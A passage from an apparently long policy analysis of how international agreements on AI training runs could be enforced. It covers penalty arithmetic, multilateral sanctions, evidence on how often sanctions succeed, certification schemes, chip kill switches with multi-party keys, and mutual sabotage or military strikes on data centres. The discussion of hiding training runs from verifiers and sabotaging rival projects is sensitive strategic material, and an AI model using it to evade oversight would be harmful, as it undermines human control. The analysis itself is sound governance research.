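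Daley argues that a country that expects its lead to become decisive has no incentive to join an agreement that includes monitoring, since early warning would help its rivals. He notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, and he doubts that a race for a lasting monopoly would offer the same basis for restraint. The country whose violation would matter most may therefore never agree to the penalties.

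One objection is that the lead might not last. The $5 trillion could be $500 billion a year for ten years. If rivals caught up after six months, the advantage would be worth only $250 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of it would be worth $25 billion. After the $20 billion cost of the run, the expected gain would be $5 billion, which a penalty as low as $5.3 billion could outweigh. The other countries would also recover their power to punish, so the violator would only have postponed the penalty. Daley therefore thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

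But a government might use a short technical lead to do something permanent, such as disabling a rival's weapons or data centres. The length of the lead would then matter less than what the government could do with it.

The run may also fail to produce a decisive advantage. A compute threshold covers many runs, and presumably few, if any, could bring one. Llama 3.1 405B was well above the EU's threshold and did not make Meta immune to regulators. If the government put its chance of success at 1 per cent instead of 10, the expected gain would fall from $480 billion to $30 billion, and the necessary penalty to about $32 billion. But deterrence depends on what the government believes, so a government that wrongly expects to win will be as hard to deter as if it were right.

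The violator might also build a system it cannot control. Suppose the run has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion, a fifth of which falls on the violator. Its expected loss is then $400 billion, which reduces its expected gain from $480 billion to $80 billion. The necessary penalty falls to about $94 billion. If the violator put the risk at 3 per cent, it would expect to lose from the run even without a penalty.

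A selfish government could still go ahead at a risk of 2 per cent, even though the world's expected loss would be $2 trillion, four times the $500 billion the violator expects to gain from its chance of dominance. Scher and Thiergart make the general point that the benefits go mainly to the developer while the catastrophic risks fall on all humanity, so each country may decide to race even if all of them would have preferred a joint limit.

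People disagree widely about how likely a hidden run is to end in disaster. MIRI thinks that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and a government that agreed would not need the threat of a penalty to deter it. Mild sanctions could at most deter governments that already expect little from a hidden run, because they think the lead would be short, the run would probably fail or the system would be dangerous. A large country might give up a run worth $5 billion to keep its access to foreign chips. But if its leaders thought they had a 10 per cent chance of lasting dominance and only a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the penalty would have to be about $540 billion to deter them.

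## Can many small sanctions add up to a deterrent?

Small sanctions from many countries can together deter a company if the countries that are its largest markets take part. Getting them to take part is difficult because each country saves money by leaving the punishment to others. Deterring a powerful state would require a larger sanction from each country, which could be very expensive to impose.

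### What the sanctions could be

Suppose an inspectorate finds that a developer has hidden a training run. Governments could bar the developer's products from their markets or stop buying them for schools and tax offices. Chip makers could refuse its orders, and cloud companies could refuse to rent it computing power. Insurers could charge it more, and every country where it has a data centre could inspect monthly instead of yearly.

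Some of these measures cost the people who take them much more than others do. An insurer that raises a premium from $30 million to $45 million earns more, and has its own reason to raise it if hiding a run suggests that the developer is a bad risk. A chip maker that refuses an order loses a sale, and a country that bars a product may have to use a worse or more expensive one.

### Adding up the losses

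If n actors can each impose a loss d, and each takes part with probability r, the expected sanction is

n × r × d.

In an earlier example, a company gained $2 billion by hiding a run and releasing its model four months early. If the chance of a formal finding against it is 95 per cent, the losses that follow must average about $2.1 billion to deter it. Suppose that 20 countries could each cost the company $150 million in profit, and that each would do so with a probability of 0.75. The expected sanction after a finding is

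20 × 0.75 × $150 million = $2.25 billion.

That is enough, although no single country takes away more than 7.5 per cent of the company's gain.

If three of the 20 countries abstain and all the markets are the same size, the expected sanction falls by 15 per cent, to about $1.9 billion, and the company would profit from cheating. Real markets are unequal, so the calculation has to multiply r by d for each country and add the results. If the three countries that abstain have the largest markets, and those markets account for 70 per cent of the $3 billion that the company could lose, the other 17 can take at most $900 million.

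| Market sizes | All 20 may take part | Three largest abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2.25 billion | $1.91 billion |
| Three markets hold 70% | $2.25 billion | $675 million |

The company may also recover some of its losses by selling more to the countries that abstain. If it recovered half, the $675 million would shrink to about $340 million.

The formula doesn't work for supplies such as chips, because one willing seller may be enough. If each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing the violator, two suppliers will both refuse 81 per cent of the time, but 20 suppliers will all refuse only 12 per cent of the time. Having more suppliers therefore weakens this sanction, which is why the few firms that control chip supply matter so much.

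The deterrent effect also depends on whether countries decide independently. If they do, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least 12 of the 20 equal markets will act, costing the company at least $1.8 billion. If they all copy one another, the company faces a 75 per cent chance of losing $3 billion and a 25 per cent chance of losing nothing. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a company that enjoys risk would be less deterred by the second.

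### Why each country would rather leave it to the others

Suppose that joining a sanction costs each of 20 countries $15 million, because its businesses have to switch to a more expensive service. Deterring the next hidden run is worth $100 million to each country, and each participant raises the chance of deterring it by five percentage points. Taking part therefore gains a country $5 million and costs it $15 million, so it does better to stay out, whatever the others do. If each country follows its own interest, none will take part, even though each would come out $85 million ahead if all 20 did.

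Doubts about guilt make taking part even less attractive. If punishing an innocent company would cost a country $20 million in compensation, and its government is 70 per cent sure that the company is guilty, the expected cost of taking part rises to $21 million. Shared evidence that every government can check for itself might raise the government's confidence to 99 per cent, which would lower the cost to $15.2 million. But the benefit is still only $5 million, so the government does better to leave the punishment to others.

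Checkable evidence can also help indirectly, by making it harder for governments to dispute the facts as an excuse for inaction, as Roberts suspected some American allies of doing. Other countries could then put pressure on a government that plainly had no doubts about the facts and still did nothing.

A country with enough at stake may act alone. If deterring the next run were worth $1 billion to one large country, the five percentage points its sanction adds to the chance of deterrence would be worth $50 million, well above the cost. But the sanctions would then depend on that country's goodwill, which spreading them across many countries was supposed to avoid.

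### Sanctions among fishermen and farmers

Some communities police themselves successfully. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems whose users share a resource that each is tempted to overuse. In *Governing the Commons*, she identified principles shared by the arrangements that had lasted. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, these include monitoring both the resource and its users, and graduating penalties by how serious the offence is.

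Users punish one another partly because they benefit from doing so. On some irrigation systems, farmers take turns drawing water, and the next farmer in line notices at once if his neighbour takes too long because he is already waiting. Ostrom calls this kind of monitoring a by-product of using the system. Elsewhere, a person who catches a rule-breaker gains prestige. An AI company might similarly watch its rivals closely and gladly take the customers of one that other countries had barred. This would make companies less tempted to leave enforcement to others, but it would also give them a motive to make false accusations, so their claims would need independent checking.

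Later research mostly supports the principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 91 studies and 77 cases. They found at least twice as many cases that supported each principle as contradicted it. These are correlations, though, and a community that already gets on well may find it easier both to protect its forest and to agree on penalties.

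Ostrom also chose her cases narrowly. Each resource lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily on it for their income. She left out cases where users could do major harm to outsiders. The main worry about a hidden training run is harm to outsiders, and the countries that would have to punish it are not neighbours who meet every day. Her findings are a reason to start with small penalties and increase them, as Daley's graduated consequences would, but they are weak evidence that 20 governments would impose those penalties.

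In one of her cases, the dominant user was the city of Pasadena, which pumped as much water from the Raymond Basin, near Los Angeles, as the other 30 users combined. From 1914 to 1923 it refilled the basin with captured floodwater, although others pumped some of that water out. By the 1930s it would no longer pay for benefits that others enjoyed free. It tried to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, failed, and took the other users to court in 1937.

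The court referred the case to a state agency, which reported in 1943 that users were taking about a third more water each year than the basin could safely supply. Ostrom writes that the parties now shared one authoritative picture of the problem. They also knew that a judge would impose cuts if they couldn't agree, but nobody could predict whose supplies would be cut. They then negotiated a settlement. Because they had both the evidence and the threat of a court ruling, the case can't show that the evidence alone would have been enough. Countries deciding whether to punish an AI violator usually have no judge who will impose a decision if they can't agree.

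### How often economic sanctions succeed

Governments have more experience of punishing one another through trade. The best-known study of this, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, third edition, 2007), analyses 174 cases. An earlier edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 35 per cent, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*.

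That figure depends on judgment. Hufbauer and colleagues score each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then count it as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and found problems that significantly affected the policy advice drawn from the data.

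Low success rates can also be misleading because governments sometimes impose sanctions mainly to satisfy angry voters. An essay in Cato Unbound defending the Hufbauer scoring gives the example of President Reagan's symbolic measures after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Such sanctions still count as failures if the target's policy doesn't change, even though officials hardly expected it to.

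A newer dataset includes threats as well as sanctions that governments imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 did not go beyond a threat. They measure success in several ways, and the success rate can double depending on the measure.

| What counts as success | Cases | Share of all 1,412 | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
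|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave way, at least partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave way or the sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The outcome favoured the country imposing or threatening sanctions | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Threats matter because a country that expects to suffer may give way before anyone punishes it. On the broadest definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage, and threats succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases that ended there. That rate overstates how well threats work, because many imposed sanctions must have followed threats that failed. If every case had begun with a threat, the rate would be 19 per cent. The true rate lies somewhere between the two. Imposed sanctions succeeded in 37 per cent of cases, which falls within the same range, so these numbers can't establish that threats work better than sanctions.

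An AI regime would rely mostly on threats made before any country has broken the rules, which the dataset leaves out. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any country that explodes a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues count such a law only when a particular country is breaking it, because otherwise every country that never wanted a bomb would count as a success. But this also leaves out any government that wanted one and held back for fear of sanctions. The success rates therefore mostly measure how often sanctions change a policy that a government has already chosen, which is presumably harder than discouraging it beforehand.

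The dataset gives some support for countries acting together. Among cases with a known outcome, the target gave way in 51 per cent of those where several countries acted against it and in 31 per cent of those where only one did. Part of the gap may arise because countries join more readily when the target is weak or the demand is modest. The data also provide little evidence about a coalition of 20, because they list at most five participating countries per case and the United States led 48 per cent of all cases.

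Other work with the data suggests that the total cost to the target has to be high. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* reports that threats work much better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more. *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages*, a summary on the political science website PoliSciData, names severe costs and the involvement of an international institution as the two factors consistently associated with success.

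Empty threats also weaken later ones. In *Sending a Message*, an analysis of American threats from 1971 to 2000, targets were less likely to give way if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another target. In the formula's terms, a country that lets one violator off lowers the r the next one expects.

### Making trade depend on certification

The most developed design of this kind for AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in three steps:

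1. The organisation sets minimum standards and checks whether each country has adopted and can enforce them. A country might, for example, have to license training runs above 10^24 operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country's own regulator inspects its companies, so a developer's secrets don't have to go to foreign inspectors.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and refuse to export chips and other AI supplies to them.

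GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account of the plan, lists lax regulation and failure to enforce the rules as grounds for refusing a country a certificate. A country would therefore not automatically lose its certificate because of a hidden run. The threat falls mainly on governments that tolerate hidden runs, and it gives them a strong reason to find and punish those runs themselves.

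Civil aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China and the European Union have related policies. But a country that keeps out unsafe aircraft protects its own people, so it has little reason to leave enforcement to others. Barring the products of a hidden training run may not protect the country that bars them, because the products themselves may be safe to use.

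Trager and colleagues suggest countering the temptation to keep trading with a violator by requiring a country to write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Suppose continuing to trade would save a country $15 million but carry a 5 per cent chance of losing its own certificate and $1 billion of trade. The expected loss would be $50 million, so enforcing the ban would be cheaper. Having the bans in law also makes enforcement the default, so a government has to make an effort to avoid it.

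This works much better against small members than against large ones. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or collapses the strict agreement. If three countries with 70 per cent of the market left, the others would have to choose between trading with them and trading with the remaining 30 per cent, and many would probably leave too.

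The design also replaces 20 decisions with one, because if members almost always obey, the penalty depends on whether the organisation's board is willing to withdraw a certificate. Suppose the company in the earlier example would lose $3 billion if its country lost the certificate, and that 95 per cent of the bans took effect. The board would have to act at least 74 per cent of the time to deter the company. That may be too much to expect, because the major powers have different interests in how AI is regulated and would all want influence over the board.

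Withdrawing a certificate also punishes every AI company in the country for what may be one company's violation. A board would probably hesitate to do that over a single hidden run, so it would need smaller penalties to use first. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering and one of the models for the proposal, has both a grey list and a black list for countries with weak controls.

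The plan would still have two gaps. Software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and customs officers can't easily tell whether a foreign product was designed with AI from an uncertified country. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could hide a run inside a military programme without breaking these rules.

### Mild for whom?

The penalty each country must impose depends on what the violator stands to gain. The table divides the penalties worked out earlier for three violations among 20 equal countries, each of which takes part with a probability of 0.75.

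| Violation | Total penalty needed | Loss each country must threaten |
|---|---|---|
| A skipped safety filing | $2.1 million | $140,000 |
| A model released four months early | $2.1 billion | $140 million |
| A state's 10% chance of lasting dominance | $505 billion | $34 billion |

The sanctions for the early release could well be mild for each country that imposes them but severe in total for the developer. Suppose businesses in each country spend $300 million on the developer's service, half of which is profit. If a rival's service is just as good but 5 per cent more expensive, each country that switches pays an extra $15 million and deprives the developer of $150 million in profit.

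That ratio depends on having a good alternative. If customers would pay 50 per cent more for the model from the hidden run than for its rivals, giving it up would cost each country $150 million, as much as the developer loses. The sanctions would therefore cost the most when the violation had succeeded, and the least early on, before customers had come to depend on the new model.

Against a large state, these sanctions would not be mild for anyone. Few countries could inflict a $34 billion loss without giving up a great deal of trade themselves, and the state could retaliate against each of them separately. Much of the harm would also fall on people who had no part in the decision to cheat. A research review, CEPR's *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, finds remarkable agreement among studies that sanctions do serious and often lasting damage to the living conditions of most people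 in the target country. Bans aimed at the company or agency behind the run would harm fewer people, but would cost the state much less.

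## Would near-certain detection keep coercive power dispersed?

Near-certain detection would probably make coercion rarer, but somebody would still need the power to coerce. Violators may refuse to pay fines, inspectors may have to search for hidden data centres, and somebody may have to stop a training run before it ends. If the violator is a company, the rules can require several parties to agree before anyone uses these powers. Keeping coercion within such rules is much harder when the violator is a powerful state.

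### How mild penalties limit abuse

Enforcers make mistakes, and when violators are rare, many alarms will be false. An authority can refund a wrongful fine but cannot reverse the bombing of another country's data centre.

An enforcer may also abuse its power. Suppose a corrupt official threatens an innocent developer with a false finding unless it pays a bribe, and the developer thinks the finding would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an appeal. If violations bring in $1 billion and the certainty of a sanction is only 5 per cent, the penalty has to be $20 billion to deter them, so the developer might pay up to $2 billion to avoid the finding. With a certainty of 95 per cent, a penalty of $1.05 billion is enough, and the developer would pay at most $105 million. The smaller penalty also limits the political favours a government could extract with the same threat.

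Small penalties are easier to misuse in other ways, because they attract less attention. A government that disliked a company could inspect it every week, or suspend its licence for a month whenever it was about to release a model. Each measure would look minor and reversible, but the company might lose customers permanently. Mild sanctions therefore need limits on how often an enforcer can use them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

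Enforcers can also abuse what they know. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier's tests could return very little information, such as "pass" or "fail". Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, so a verifier that received one such answer a day would need about 18 billion years to copy it.

Smaller secrets, such as which training method a developer used, are harder to protect. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a verifier that picked its own tests could work out the method. The developer could ask to see the tests first, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would make the tests easier to cheat. The tests would also depend on security features in chips, which have a mixed record. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

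### What happens when a violator refuses to pay

A company ordered to pay a $1.05 billion fine will compare it with the cost of refusing. If refusing carries a 90 per cent chance of losing a licence worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $4.5 billion, so the company pays. If the authority can only respond with another fine, the company can refuse that one too. The final penalty has to be one that works without the company's consent, such as freezing its bank account or cutting off its electricity.

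The criminologist John Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, arranges a regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and moves up only if the company keeps resisting. In his example, the later steps are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases end there. Braithwaite argues that this happens because companies know the regulator can impose severe penalties, and that persuasion would be less successful without them.

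*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that regulators do best when they have large sanctions and many smaller ones, but keep them in the background as much as possible. If that is right, mild sanctions could deter AI developers only if a severe one backed them, as the threat of years in prison backed Hawaii's three-day jail terms.

The pyramid also shows why a severe power isn't enough alone. Braithwaite describes regulators whose only effective sanction is to withdraw a licence, such as by taking a television station off the air. That is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the threat has little credibility. An international body whose only power was to shut down a country's data centres would likewise have little credibility if it threatened to do so over a late declaration.

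The evidence for the theory is thinner than its influence suggests. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. These regulators may not have needed to because the threat was effective enough, or they may have been timid or too close to the industries they supervised. Braithwaite acknowledges that the data cannot show how effective the agencies were.

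He later limited the theory himself in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, which cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues finding that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. The paper concludes that violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive. Resistance movements are very different from regulators, so this is weak evidence about revoking licences, but it is a reason to doubt that adding air strikes to the top of the pyramid would make fines work better.

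For a company, the top of the enforcement pyramid already exists, because its government has courts and police. A rule on training runs would give the government another reason to use those powers but would not require new ones. No equivalent body has authority over states. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, adds that "big sticks are expensive" and demand a lot of a state, so small countries would probably have to rely on large ones to enforce the rules.

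Weak regulators can also respond to continued resistance by recruiting more partners, a strategy John Braithwaite's website calls a "pyramid of networked escalation". For AI, these partners might be cloud companies at first, then chip makers, then the governments of the violator's main markets. This would spread the power at the top of the pyramid among many bodies, though each would still be tempted to leave the punishment to others. A state that made its own chips and had a large home market could probably hold out for a long time.

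### The powers that detection needs

Near-certain detection requires a lot of power over people who have done nothing wrong. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Officials may interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in their organisations. After the treaty's Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the country being inspected has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search anyone who leaves it in the meantime.

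The United States and China would hold most of these powers. They are the council's first members, each runs its own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body must share everything it learns with both. Other countries would find it hard to catch up. Baker and colleagues note that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They suggest that states with weaker agencies could rely on the stronger ones, but those states would then have to trust a great power's account of who had cheated.

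The need for surveillance would also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 in five years. Verifiers would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting research into better training methods instead. That would spare the owners of home computers but give governments power over what scientists may study and publish.

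Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument if such a system could arrive soon. It is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible, because the treaty would create a surveillance system to guard against a danger that doesn't exist now and may never exist.

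Baker and colleagues also warn about verification tools that can be used for enforcement. A power meter can only monitor what a data centre is doing, while a chip that blocks prohibited work provides better assurance because it would do so even in a hidden facility. But whoever decides what the chip will run could also use it against a company or country that had kept the rules. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

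They also describe a version that lets the verifier see what is happening without being able to stop it:

1. Each chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence.
2. The owner issues the licences, using a small set of its own chips that the verifier knows about.
3. The verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so it knows about every licence they issue.

The owner could not keep a hidden data centre running, and the verifier could not switch off a compliant one. Someone might still sabotage the chips that issue the licences, so the owner would keep spares in highly secure places. The drawback is that a verifier who noticed a violation would need some other way to stop it.

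### Who holds the off-switch?

Doing without an off-switch has a large drawback, because stopping most training runs early can lower the necessary penalty far more than punishing every violator afterwards. Many designers therefore want one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and six include either kill switches or licences that chips need to keep working.

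*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that AI chips regularly obtain authorisation from the company that provides them, and stop working without it. It compares this to remotely disabling a stolen iPhone. If one company supplied most of the world's AI chips, that company, or the government that regulates it, could disable most of the world's AI. Either could threaten to do so in a trade dispute unrelated to training runs.

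Anyone who stole the key would have the same power. Baker and colleagues add that manufacturers typically cannot fix a hardware security flaw after making the chip, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Designers can reduce these dangers by using known cryptographic methods to split the key so that, for example, at least three of five holders must act together to use it. Suppose each holder independently approves 80 per cent of justified shutdowns and 5 per cent of wrongful ones.

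| Holders who must approve | Chance that a justified shutdown happens | Chance that a wrongful shutdown happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | over 99.9% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | almost zero |

Requiring three of the five to agree protects well against abuse while still allowing most justified shutdowns. It also works fairly well if the violator holds one of the keys and refuses to use it, because at least three of the other four will approve 82 per cent of the time. If all five had to agree, the violator could block the shutdown.

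These figures depend on the holders deciding independently. If three of them belong to one alliance and always vote together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown rises to 5 per cent, because the alliance can order a shutdown on its own. The choice of keyholders therefore matters as much as their number.

Requiring approval from several parties can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Requiring everyone's approval for a shutdown lets each holder protect the owner of the chips, but requiring it for the chips to keep running lets each holder shut them down by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues mention a licensing system of this general kind as a way to disable the chips of a country that leaves the agreement. If it required the consent of all five holders, and each wrongly withheld it 5 per cent of the time, the chips would stop without good reason 23 per cent of the time. If any three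 licences were enough, the chips would stop only if at least three holders refused.

They also mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that each could permanently disable the other's chips. Fear of retaliation would discourage both from using them. But a country with a large hidden facility could disable its rival's chips, lose its own declared ones in return, and still have the hidden chips. Better detection of hidden sites would make this arrangement safer.

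### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect powerful states to stop one another's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A worried state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It might then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage the training, openly attack the cooling or power systems, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. A state that expected this would have little reason to race for superintelligence.

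The plan assumes that detection is already fairly easy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and that at most companies a spy needs only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack. This is plausible for the largest projects, but less so for small data centres. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. If a state hid a facility well, its rivals could do neither.

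MAIM also lets any rival that feels threatened act alone. If five rivals each have a 2 per cent chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is almost 10 per cent. If better evidence lowered each rival's chance of error to 0.2 per cent, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want inspections for this reason, and think the threat of attack would persuade states to accept them. They suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous new model. They also want states to share off-switches, as a less violent way to stop a project. The inspections would make force more selective but wouldn't replace it because, they write, "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

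Some kinds of monitoring could make the standoff more dangerous. A developer that watches its own systems closely will catch more saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states would have only the threat of missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Better internal security would remove some of the steps between spying and bombing, which give governments time to back down.

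### Force under a treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets out a legal procedure for similar measures. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

Any member may take such action if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must follow milder measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. The council reviews the action, and other members promise not to retaliate if the action followed the rules. A country that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and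 hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and other countries may still attack it if it works on superintelligence afterwards.

These conditions make abuse harder than it would be under MAIM, where no one has to justify an attack. But in one respect, the draft makes attacking a site easier than inspecting it. The whole council must consent to a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A member can launch a Protective Action without the council's approval, because the review comes later. If the review also requires consensus, a council member that abused the power could block the finding against itself.

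Scher and colleagues assume that monitoring and intelligence will usually reveal a secret project in time to stop it. They acknowledge that such detection does nothing to prevent open violations. If a government announces a prohibited training run, the violation is already known, and other countries can respond only with sanctions or force.

For secret violations, better detection could make force either rarer or more common. Suppose intelligence agencies know that exactly one of ten suspicious sites is breaking the rules, but not which. If a government thinks a successful violation would cost it $5 trillion, destroying a site that has a 10 per cent chance of being the right one is worth $500 billion. It will attack all ten sites, nine of them innocent, if each attack costs it $400 billion, but none if each costs $1 trillion. If the agencies could identify the site breaking the rules, the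 government would attack only that one in either case.

Now suppose a new detection method identifies the violator almost with certainty. Both governments would attack that one site and leave the other nine alone. The government that would have acted on slight suspicion would make one attack instead of ten, while the cautious government would make one instead of none. If the violator expects this, it may never start the run, and then neither government would attack.

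Good records could also help an attacker choose military targets, a risk that Baker and colleagues acknowledge in declaring data-centre locations. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk, and suggest that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger. But shielding a data centre would be difficult. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.
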